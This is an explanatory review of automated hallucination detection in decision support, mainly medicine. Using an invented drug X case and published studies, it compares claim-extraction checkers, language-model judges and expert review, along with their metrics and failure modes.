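# Automated hallucination detection for decision support: claim-extraction checkers, language-model judges and domain experts

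## What counts as a hallucination when an answer informs a decision

Automated hallucination detection is the use of software to find hallucinations, which are statements in a language model's output that are false or not supported by the evidence they should rest on. Detection matters most in decision support, where a person uses the output to choose an action, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a lawyer choosing an argument. This use is already common. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report in *First, do NOHARM* that 66% of American physicians use language models. Specialists could check every answer by hand, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have built programs that do part of the checking. Anyone who builds such a program has to decide which errors it should catch, and a single answer can go wrong in several ways at once.

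### An invented example

Here is an invented case; neither the patient nor drug X exists. A 68-year-old man has type 2 diabetes. His record lists a kidney filtration rate of 41, from a test eleven months ago, and an episode of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) in 2019. The guideline for his condition has two lines on drug X. Doctors should consider it for adults with type 2 diabetes and a filtration rate of 45 or higher, which is a weak recommendation, and they should not give it to anyone who has had pancreatitis. His doctor asks a language model about drug X and gets this answer:

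> The patient has type 2 diabetes, could not tolerate metformin, and has a kidney filtration rate of 41. The guideline strongly recommends drug X at a filtration rate of 30 or higher. His rate is above that limit, so drug X will not harm his kidneys.

| Part of the answer | What a careful doctor would find | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Could not tolerate metformin (a common diabetes drug) | Nothing in the record either way | Lack of support in a source |
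| Filtration rate of 41 | The record has 41, but a test today would give 28 | Falsity in the world |
| "Strongly recommends" | The guideline has only "consider" | Contradiction of a source |
| 30 or higher | The guideline has 45 | Contradiction of a source |
| "So drug X will not harm his kidneys" | A limit for offering a drug is no evidence that the drug is harmless | Faulty inference |
| (Nothing about pancreatitis) | The guideline rules out drug X for this man | Omission |

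A checker has to detect contradictions and unsupported claims differently, though people often confuse the two. To catch the wrong threshold, it needs only the relevant line of the guideline. To catch the metformin claim, it has to search the whole record and find no support, and even then the claim may be true, since the patient could have mentioned it during the consultation. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for checking clinical documents against patient records, gives the example of an appendectomy that never happened. No line in the record contradicts it, so a checker can rely only on the absence of evidence. Older research calls a contradiction of the source an "intrinsic" hallucination and an unverifiable addition an "extrinsic" one, a distinction that *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) traces to early survey work.

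The filtration rate is a different problem because the model copied the figure correctly, and no checker given only the record could find anything wrong with it.

An answer can draw a faulty inference even when every fact in it is right. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), on a model that screens medical answers for risk, gives an example in which an answer recommends a statin and cites real guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force. The guidance excludes people with LDL cholesterol above 190 mg/dL, and the patient's is 195. The report points out that the statin may still be the right treatment, because the error is in the stated reason. A checker that flags the citation has therefore found a flaw in the argument but hasn't shown that the advice is bad.

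A missing warning is not a statement, so an omission is strictly not a hallucination, but it may be the most dangerous item in the table. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on real requests from general physicians to specialists, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined AI-written notes of doctors' consultations and found 84 hallucinated sentences and 286 omissions that could have changed a diagnosis or treatment. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the first counts missing actions and the second missing sentences, but both suggest that even a perfect checker of statements would miss most of the serious errors.

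### Faithful to the source, wrong for the patient

Researchers call an answer faithful when its source supports everything in it. Suppose the record had listed a rate of 47, and the model had copied that figure, quoted the threshold of 45 correctly and written "consider". Suppose it had also left out the metformin claim and the conclusion that drug X will not harm the patient's kidneys. The record or the guideline would then support everything in the answer, but the doctor would still be about to give drug X to a man who has had pancreatitis and whose kidneys have got much worse since the last test.

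Part of the difficulty is that a doctor has to apply a guideline written for a population to a single patient. The LingSante report makes the same point about medication advice, which can be safe for one patient but unsafe for another who has different contraindications or takes other medicines. Sources also become outdated, and Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, warn that a model that looks up documents before answering can do worse if those documents are poor or out of date.

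Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, go further and object to using guidelines as a standard of truth at all. They argue that guidelines are fairly coarse human summaries that often hide uncertainty and differences between patients, and that researchers should train and test medical AI on what happened to real patients after treatment. That seems right as a long-term aim, but nobody knows the outcome when a doctor reads an answer, so the guideline remains the practical thing to check against. Agreement with it shows that the advice is defensible, which usually means that it is good.

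It also matters which error a checker catches. Removing the fabricated metformin claim from the example answer leaves the recommendation unchanged, but correcting the altered limit from 30 back to 45 reverses it, because 41 is then below the limit. A limit of 30 also doesn't look wrong to a reader who does not know the guideline by heart. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, raises concerns about errors of this kind, such as a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who does not reliably follow treatment and should come back in three. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) reports that clinicians correcting AI drafts often change small details that carry the clinical meaning, such as names, doses and the particulars of a test.

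Granstedt and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, build this into their definition by counting only plausible errors as hallucinations. How plausible an error is depends on the reader. A false diagnosis in a summary of a patient's record, they write, would convince anyone except a doctor who knows that patient's history well. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of research on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, reports that physicians missed on average two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. Granstedt and colleagues also separate impactful hallucinations from benign ones, and add that a benign one can become impactful later. The metformin claim could become impactful because, once it is in the record, the next doctor may never offer the man metformin.

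### Two families of checker, and the expert they stand in for

An extraction-based checker splits the answer into claims, each a self-contained statement that someone could check alone (splitting well is itself a hard problem). It then finds a reference for each claim, such as the guideline or the patient record, and a component called the verifier compares the two and gives a verdict. A verdict that something is hallucinated is a flag. For the invented answer, such a checker could show the doctor that the threshold is wrong and quote the correct line, which is about as useful as a flag can be. However, it can miss bad inferences between claims and facts that the answer omits. "His rate is above that limit, so drug X will not harm his kidneys" can be split into two claims without the "so", which leaves the inference unchecked, and there is no claim to check about the pancreatitis that the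 answer left out.

A whole-answer judge is a language model that reads the entire answer without splitting it into claims, usually alongside a source, and decides whether it contains a hallucination. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used to judge summaries of news articles. The judge receives the article, the summary and a one-line definition of hallucination, and must return a reason and the shortest hallucinated stretch of text, or "none". If it returns any text, the whole summary counts as hallucinated. Because this kind of judge reads the whole argument, it may detect a conclusion that does not follow. But the prompt asks only for the first hallucination the judge can find. In the invented answer, that could well be the one about metformin, and the doctor would not be told about the threshold.

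Claim-extraction checkers and language-model judges are both meant to replace an expert who reads with the decision in mind. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to do this reading. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript of the consultation and checked the transcript for anything relevant that the note lacked. They marked an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or the treatment, and a clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements. The specialists in Wu and colleagues' study rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, so they could penalize an answer for failing to mention an action. Neither kind of checker penalizes such omissions by default.

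The reason to automate hallucination detection is to save experts' time. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, found that hospital specialists took 33.6 minutes on average to reach a decision on a complex case, usually with about seven specialists in the discussion, at a cost of roughly $140. Checking someone else's answer should take less time than reaching a decision. Expert review takes time and money in research too. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, a survey of how people evaluate hallucinations by hand, counted one hallucination paper that used a language model as judge in 2023 and 40 in 2024.

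### Scoring a checker against people

Researchers test a checker by comparing its flags with human labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports one such comparison. Mistral-7B, a small model, answered 300 general-knowledge questions, and a human annotator labelled each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged the same answers, with instructions to flag an answer only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false claim. The counts below follow from the study's published error figures.

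| | GPT-5.4 flags it | GPT-5.4 does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: hallucinated | 136 | 17 | 153 |
| Human label: correct | 40 | 107 | 147 |

Four measures come out of a table like this:

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are real hallucinations: 136 of 176, or 77%.
- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of real hallucinations that the checker flags: 136 of 153, or 89%.
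- **Specificity** is the share of correct answers (or correct claims, if the checker works claim by claim) that it leaves alone: 107 of 147, or 73%.
- **Cohen's kappa** is the agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

The judge and the annotator agree on 243 of 300 answers, or 0.81. The judge flags 58.7% of answers and the annotator 51%, so if both labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on "hallucinated" 29.9% of the time and on "correct" 20.3%, about 0.50 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.62. Two human annotators reached 0.81 on a different set of 300 answers from the same study.

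About half the answers in this table are hallucinated, which raises precision. Where errors are rare, a checker with the same recall and specificity produces far more false alarms for each hallucination it catches. Precision and recall also mean different things in different studies. Wu and colleagues apply them to a model's recommended actions rather than a checker's output, so low recall there means the model left out treatment the patient needed.

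### Why published rates do not compare

Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the same 300 answers again, this time counting an answer as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the reference. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of them. Recall rose to 100%, but specificity fell to 2% and kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.02.

The references in these question sets are short, often just a name or a date. An answer that gives the right name and adds a true detail goes beyond its reference, so it fails a test of faithfulness but passes a test of factual correctness. In a separate experiment, removing such extra material from answers lowered the false-positive rate under the faithfulness prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.7, another leading model, received the same faithfulness prompt and reached a kappa of 0.69 on the Mistral answers, apparently because it applied the instruction more loosely. Two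 judges given the same definition may therefore apply it differently. Faithfulness is still often what the user wants from a summary, or from an answer that should rest on a particular guideline.

Definitions differ just as much among human studies. Huang and colleagues count a recommendation or its rationale as a hallucination if it conflicts with current clinical guidelines or contradicts the case data. Atasoy and colleagues' prompt defines a hallucination as "information that is not supported by the article". The metformin claim contradicts nothing, so it passes under the wording of Huang and colleagues' definition. That verdict is less clear because they also asked their reviewers to look for unsupported statements. The claim is a hallucination under Atasoy and colleagues' definition if the patient's record takes the place of the article. A true and useful medical fact from outside the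 record would be one too.

Other definitions are broader still. Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition on Arabic question answering, put fabricated, unsupported and factually incorrect claims under one label. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) also counts harmful recommendations and failures to follow instructions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that the problem is too many definitions, and that every researcher should first state what counts as the truth, which is the source document in summarization and the world in open question answering. Many researchers do not state this. Of the 64 human evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, five gave no definition, and in 11 papers the surveyors could not tell what the annotators had checked the output against. Only seven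 checked it against knowledge outside the input.

The hallucination rate also depends on the unit counted. Huang and colleagues count a whole case if it contains one bad item, and report rates from 6% to 31% for seven models that are now old. Asgari and colleagues count sentences, and report a rate of 1.47% (191 of 12,999). The sentences came from 450 notes, so if no note had more than one hallucinated sentence, 42% of the notes contained a hallucination.

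## Extracting claims that can be checked

The verifier in an extraction-based checker works only on the claims it receives. If the extractor drops a statement, nobody checks it, and if the extractor rewords a statement, the verifier may check something the model never wrote. Extraction has four steps, though many systems merge some of them into one prompt:

1. Select the statements that evidence could confirm or refute.
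2. Replace pronouns and phrases like "that limit" with what they refer to.
3. Split the text into single claims.
4. Keep the qualifiers that each claim needs, such as doses, dates and hedges.

### The drug X answer, split by hand

| Words in the answer | Good split | Bad split |
|---|---|---|
| "has type 2 diabetes, could not tolerate metformin" | (a) The patient has type 2 diabetes. (b) The patient could not tolerate metformin. | The patient has diabetes and could not tolerate metformin. |
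| "strongly recommends drug X at a filtration rate of 30 or higher" | (a) The guideline's recommendation of drug X in type 2 diabetes is strong. (b) The guideline recommends drug X in type 2 diabetes at a filtration rate of 30 or higher. | The guideline recommends drug X. |
| "His rate is above that limit" | The patient's filtration rate of 41 is above the guideline's limit for drug X. | His rate is above that limit. |
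| "so drug X will not harm his kidneys" | Because the patient's filtration rate is above the guideline's limit, drug X will not harm his kidneys. | Drug X will not harm his kidneys. |

With the good split, a verifier that has the guideline can find that the recommendation is weak and that the limit is 45, and report the two errors separately. The bad split produces the claim "the guideline recommends drug X", which is close enough to the truth to pass, so the verifier misses both errors.

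The phrase "that limit" could mean the number 30 or the limit in the guideline. 41 is above 30 but not above the guideline's limit. An extractor that replaces the phrase with the number therefore turns a sentence that misleads the doctor into a true claim.

Selection is easy here because a doctor could check every statement in the answer. It would be harder if the answer ended with "start drug X today". Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present Claimify, an extractor from Microsoft Research, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They treat recommendations about what someone ought to do as unverifiable, so Claimify would leave this one out. That makes sense for general fact-checking, but in decision support the advice is the most important part of the answer. A medical checker would first have to turn it into a checkable claim, such as "the guideline supports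 drug X for this patient".

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, selects claims by their source instead. It verifies a claim if the claim has a citation or depends on an earlier sentence that has one. In the paper's example, a sentence about why solar cells have improved inherits its citation from the sentence before it. A claim that new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane has no source, so the system does not check it against evidence. A medical checker can't use this rule, because it would skip the fabricated metformin claim, which has no source either.

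Models may also be bad at selecting claims. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) tested recent models on finding claims in companies' stock-market filings, and every model's precision was below 18% against the claims that human annotators had marked. The same models were much better at categorizing claims already found. This is probably a harsh test, because filings are far longer than a medical answer. The score also depends on what the annotators chose to mark. *PaperTrail* (2026), which deals with checking answers about scientific papers, points out that no dataset lists every atomic claim in its texts, so a valid claim can count as an error.

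### Sentences, atomic claims and triplets

The sentence is the simplest unit because ordinary software can find sentence boundaries, but one sentence can contain both a true statement and a false one, and a single verdict can't describe both. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks hospital summaries against patient records, split the same summaries into sentences and into atomic claims. In summaries written by doctors, 19.8% of the sentences were not statements that could be true or false, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. Only 0.4% of the atomic claims had this problem. Clinicians also agreed with each other more often about atomic claims than about sentences (88.5% against 84.7% for AI-written summaries, and 73.3% against 66.6% for the doctors' own). On the AI-written summaries, however, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final labels slightly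 better for sentences than for atomic claims.

Two earlier systems popularized atomic claims. FActScore (2023) splits a text into atomic facts and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Its developers tested it on AI-written biographies. SAFE (2024) adds instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt and uses a separate prompt to make each claim understandable on its own. It then checks the claims with Google searches. Many later extractors are variations on these two.

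A triplet is more rigid. It has a subject, a relation and an object, like an entry in a database. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection*, compare the units on a sentence about the song "I Ran (So Far Away)", which wrongly dates its first performance by the band A Flock of Seagulls to 1983. Splitting it in the style of FActScore gives five short statements, some of which overlap, and one of them is just that the song "was originally performed". Splitting it into triplets gives three:

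- (I Ran, originally performed by, A Flock of Seagulls)
- (I Ran, released in, 1983)
- (A Flock of Seagulls, is, English new wave band)

The triplets are tidier, and the wrong date appears in only one of them. But even in this example, chosen to show triplets at their best, the meaning changes slightly. The sentence gives 1983 as the year the band performed the song, while the triplet gives it as the year the song was released.

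### RefChecker

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built RefChecker, which uses a language model to extract triplets from an answer. A checker, which can be a large language model or a much smaller model trained to compare texts, then compares each triplet with a reference. It labels the triplet "entailment" if the reference supports it, "contradiction" if the reference conflicts with it, and "neutral" if the reference does neither. FActScore has only two labels, supported and not supported. In the drug X answer, RefChecker's labels would distinguish the metformin claim (neutral) from the wrong threshold (contradiction).

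To test the system, the researchers collected 100 questions for models to answer from memory, 100 to answer with documents retrieved from the web, and 100 to answer with a document supplied by the user. Seven models produced 2,100 answers, and an extractor based on Anthropic's Claude 2 turned them into about 11,000 triplets for people to label. Two annotators labelled 23% of the triplets and agreed on 95% of those. The share of contradictions fell from 25% when models answered from memory to 13% with retrieved documents and 6% with a supplied one. Because people labelled only what the extractor had found, these figures leave out any claims it missed.

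The researchers tested extraction separately. Precision here means the share of extracted triplets that are faithful to the answer, and recall means the share of the answer's claims that the extractor found. These are the scores in Hu, Ru and colleagues' preprint, *REFCHECKER* (2024):

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 88.6% | 8.7 |
| Claude 2 | 89.8% | 86.6% | 6.9 |
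| Mistral 7B, trained for extraction | 90.5% | 84.8% | 1.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.7% | 80.2% | 5.7 |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 82.2% | 68.2% | 1.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo did the grading and agreed with human graders more than 90% of the time on 30 samples. All these models are old now. Encouragingly, training brought a small model close to GPT-4's performance in a fifth of the running time. But GPT-4, the best of the models, still missed about one claim in nine.

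The preprint also compares units for checking, using seven checkers. It scores them by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three labels. Compared with checking whole answers, checking triplets scored about 10 points higher and checking sentences scored 5 points higher. Checking short statements like FActScore's scored 3.5 points lower than checking sentences, partly because the statements overlapped. RefChecker's overall lead over earlier systems is less clear. The preprint reports a lead of 6.8 to 26.1 points over the best rival, and the published abstract reports 18.2 to 27.2, but the published list of contributions still has the older figures.

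Triplets have no slot for conditions. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. Similarly, a triplet can hold "the guideline recommends drug X" but has no place for "at a filtration rate of 45 or higher". *TriQua* (2026) addresses this by keeping a basic triplet and attaching each qualifier separately. A claim about the population of France, for instance, could have one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion of overseas departments. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition on finding hallucinated words in several languages, kept RefChecker's design but rebuilt both the extractor and the checker on Claude. Claimify and several other recent extractors write claims as short full sentences, which leave room for conditions.

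### Claimify

Claimify first splits an answer into sentences and gives each one some of the surrounding text as context. A language model then takes each sentence through three stages. In selection, it drops sentences with nothing verifiable and trims the unverifiable parts from the rest. In disambiguation, it looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. In decomposition, it writes the claims and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets. For example, if the user asked about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" can become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The brackets are useful for decision support because they let a doctor see which words the extractor added.

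Disambiguation is the unusual stage in Claimify. Suppose an answer credits AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would conclude that each did one, and Claimify rewrites the sentence that way. If the context doesn't help, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. It is sensible not to guess, but an ambiguous sentence in a treatment plan is a risk, so a medical checker should show the doctor the sentences it skipped.

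Metropolitansky and Larson measure coverage by breaking each sentence into small pieces of information. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains three, of which only the numbers of stars and stripes are verifiable. A good extractor covers those two and leaves out "iconic". An extractor that returns "the flag has numerous stars and stripes" detects that the sentence contains a factual claim but omits both numbers.

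They test for lost context by checking whether the missing words would change the verdict. A language model rewrites each claim with as much context as possible, and they then search for evidence on both versions and compare the results. Suppose John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast about electric cars, but the extracted claim is only that he supports government regulation. A search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare, and the checker would mark a true statement false. Omissions that wouldn't change the verdict don't count against a claim. This approach seems better than asking annotators whether a claim feels complete.

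The researchers ran Claimify and three other extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, with Google as the search engine:

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details left out | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
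| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify has the best overall balance, but its lead over SAFE comes mostly from leaving out opinions and padding. The two cover verifiable details about equally well, and DnD covers more. In decision support, a useless extra claim wastes a little time, whereas a missed detail goes unchecked, so the third column of the table matters more than the fourth. Even Claimify misses about one verifiable detail in eight, so by that standard it is not good enough to rely on alone.

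The context test shows a similar gap. Of Claimify's claims, 6.5% had support as written but not after the missing context was restored, and 5.0% had support only after it was restored. Some of these changes probably come from the search engine, because evidence for a more specific claim is harder to find. Another 7.9% had support in both versions, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. The researchers give the example of "Miller has been described as an architect", which was extracted from a sentence about Donald Trump's immigration policies but could be confirmed by a page about someone who designs buildings.

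Dates are a harder problem. Claimify can flag "next year" as ambiguous, but it may miss that a sentence has no date. For example, the sentence in the drug X answer that gives a filtration rate of 41 doesn't show that the test is eleven months old.

### Errors that extraction creates

An extractor can also produce an error that was not in the answer. Chung and colleagues describe an AI-written summary of a hospital stay that listed four kinds of test, including a chest X-ray and an ultrasound of the heart. The summary then reported that the tests showed no sign of three conditions, including orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. From this the extractor produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no orbital cellulitis, which is nonsense because a heart ultrasound cannot examine the eye. Telling which of the twelve possible pairings of test and condition make sense requires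 some medical knowledge. If the verifier flags the claim, the doctor gets a warning about something the summary did not mean.

More often, an extractor loses information. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built a careful extraction pipeline for medical conclusions. It divides the text into sentences, splits these into facts, adds context, rewrites incomplete facts, and removes irrelevant and redundant ones. Two doctors rated 469 of its facts and found 96.4% of them faithful and 96.0% complete. Even with an error rate this low, an answer with 20 claims would have about an even chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim if errors were independent.

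One of the incomplete facts came from a sentence about children who take a class of arthritis drugs. The sentence gave a hazard ratio for lymphoma of 2.64 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 7.51), meaning that the cancer occurred at 2.64 times the rate in the comparison group. The extracted fact omitted both the ratio and the interval and stated only that a modestly higher risk was possible. A verifier would probably pass this because it is true, but anyone deciding whether to give a child the drug would want to know that the interval runs from a slightly lower risk to more than seven times the risk. Another source sentence attributed a benefit of melatonin during chemotherapy to "some studies", and the extractor turned this into a broader association in "some treatment settings".

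Extractors can hide errors too. A capable model may accidentally correct a claim while rewriting it, and the verifier then approves a statement that the doctor never read. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) guard against this by instructing their extractor to copy claims word for word. But a copied claim keeps its pronouns, so "his rate is above that limit" still could not be checked on its own. Claimify's brackets look like a better compromise, provided that the words outside them stay close to the original.

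### Does finer splitting help?

Claim splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can become two claims, and that further splitting could eventually produce the claim "California exists". They don't score extractors on how finely they split. Some recent prompts limit splitting instead. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tells its extractor to split only elements that are truly parallel. *MedSNIP* (2026), on verifying medical facts, uses different rules for different texts. For consumer health information, a sentence listing three side effects becomes three claims. For clinical cases, a chain of causes stays together as one claim, which would preserve the "so" in the drug X answer.

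The best argument for fine splitting is that coarse splitting lets errors through. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports on a rival method, DyDecomp, which decides whether to split each answer. On one set of chatbot answers, DyDecomp recognized 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, so a doctor using such a checker would almost never see a warning. The paper's explanation is that an unsupported answer usually mixes true and false claims, and searching with the whole answer rarely finds the evidence against the false ones.

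But the same paper finds signs that splitting claims too much adds noise. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites 2025 research that reached a similar conclusion. To address this, it scores the evidence for each part a second time, against the full original claim.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tried to explain why studies of splitting disagree. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 smaller claims, and had people mark the evidence for each one and label it true, false or unverified. The model Qwen3-14B then judged the original rumours with different kinds of help:

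| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Smaller claims with Qwen's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Smaller claims with Qwen's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

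The researchers conclude that splitting helps only when each smaller claim has its own matched evidence. Their table indicates that the gain also depended on good verdicts for the parts, because matched evidence without labels did no better than leaving the rumour whole. On a larger set of fact-checked claims, with neither matched evidence nor labels, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. Treatment advice differs from rumours, but the same problem could easily arise when checking it against a long patient record, where the evidence for each claim may be a single line.

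Splitting the evidence into smaller pieces also has mixed effects. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), using smaller chunks of text raised the number of real hallucinations caught from 63 to 72 but did not raise precision, because the verifier also made more mistakes.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared splitting an answer into claims with judging it whole, using the same judge model and equally detailed instructions. On questions about common misconceptions, judges that split the answer did about as well as whole-answer judges, and two of them did significantly better. On two sets of questions where a good answer has to be complete, every judge did worse when it split the answer, because a list of the answer's claims doesn't include what the answer left out. Zhang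 also tried splitting the reference and checking whether the answer covered each of its claims. On one of those two sets, this was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than judging the whole answer, while processing under 30% more text. Splitting the drug X guideline this way would produce a claim that doctors should not give the drug to anyone who has had pancreatitis, and the judge would find nothing in the answer that matches it.

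## Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

After extracting a claim, a checker needs to find the part of the reference that bears on it. Guidelines and patient records are often too long for the verifier, usually a language model, to read in full for every claim, so most checkers cut the reference into passages and search those. A common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a small model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The checker picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the claim's and gives them to the verifier.

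Searching for passages similar to the claim should work well when the claim is that the guideline recommends drug X at a filtration rate of 30 or higher, because the line with the correct threshold of 45 closely resembles it. It works less well for "the guideline supports drug X for this patient". The line that rules the drug out is about pancreatitis, which the claim doesn't mention, so a search could easily rank it below several passages about diabetes and kidneys. The study of cardiology guidelines found that passage size also matters.

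The verifier then assigns one of two labels (supported or not supported) or, as in RefChecker, one of three (supported, contradicted or not addressed). Separating contradicted claims from unaddressed ones is useful because the doctor should use the guideline to correct a contradicted threshold, but ask the patient about the unaddressed metformin claim.

### Why "not addressed" is the hard label

A verifier can justify "supported" or "contradicted" with one good passage. "Not addressed" is harder to justify because it requires that no such passage exist anywhere in the reference, and the verifier receives only the passages the search returned. A "not addressed" label can therefore mean that the reference has nothing on the subject, that the search missed the relevant passage, or that the verifier received the passage but failed to match it to the claim because it states the same fact in different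 words.

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, present a medical checker called CHECK that handles this label more carefully than most. It compares statements with a database of clinical trial summaries. Instead of asking for one label, it asks a language model two separate yes-or-no questions: whether the statement follows from the database, and whether its negation does. This gives four possible results:

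| | Negation follows | Negation does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement follows** | Judgment error | Fact |
| **Statement does not follow** | Hallucination | Coverage gap |

In CHECK, a coverage gap corresponds to "not addressed". The judgment error is a useful addition because it exposes cases where the verifier's judgments contradict each other or the database is inconsistent. Limiting the verifier to three labels would hide these cases.

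To see how often each result occurs, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answer 15 questions about each of 100 trials. It answered each question once with only the trial's title, once with the full registry record and once with CHECK's summary of the trial.

| What the model had | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
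| Full record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| CHECK's summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

When the model had only the title, gaps were almost as common as hallucinations. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues think many of these gaps were fabrications, since the model had so little to go on. They think the gaps in answers based on the full record were more often true details that the summaries had left out. If so, the same label means "probably false" for title-only answers and "probably true" for full-record answers, so a doctor who sees it would need to know what information the model had.

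The paper's headline result, a fall in hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%, compares the first row with the last. In the last row, the model answered from the same summaries that the checker used as its reference, and Llama 3.3 70B was also the judge. The result shows that giving a model the right document greatly reduces hallucinations, but it doesn't measure how well CHECK detects errors.

### HalluHard: following the citation

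If an answer cites its sources, a checker can look there for evidence. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. A second model adds two follow-up questions to each, and the model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. Outside the coding questions, a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source can't be found or doesn't support it.

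The judge, which runs mainly on GPT-5 mini, works in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model lists the claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to the source.
2. **Search.** A planner writes a web query, receives five results and decides whether they are enough. If not, it improves the query and tries again, up to five times. At each step it can choose about two web pages and one PDF to read in full.
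3. **Selection.** The system cuts these documents into blocks and keeps the ones closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. **Verdict.** The judge decides whether the source exists and matches the citation, and then whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, it hands the claim to a model that can browse the web for itself.

The main improvement over SAFE, the older checker that uses Google, is in the second step. SAFE reads only the short snippets on the results page, so it can miss a threshold in a table or a footnote. Fan and colleagues examined cases where their judge was right about a source's content and SAFE was wrong. In half of them, SAFE erred because it had read too little of the source.

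The two checks in the last step catch different errors. In the paper's example, a model cites a real benchmark called SimpleQA correctly but says that it covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its designers required answers that do not change over time. The claim passes the citation check but fails the content check, as would the wrong threshold for drug X. Content errors seem harder to eliminate. On research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's citation failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Both models are about a year old, so the rates are out of date, but a doctor who checks only that a cited guideline exists would still miss most content errors.

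The hallucination rate is a simple ratio:

H = 100 × (hallucinated claims) / (extracted and verifiable claims)

To limit costs, the researchers sampled five claims per answer. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on the medical guideline questions was 85.6% without web search and 29.2% with it. These rates are high partly because the judge fails a whole claim if the source does not support every part of it. However, the rates exclude claims without a citation.

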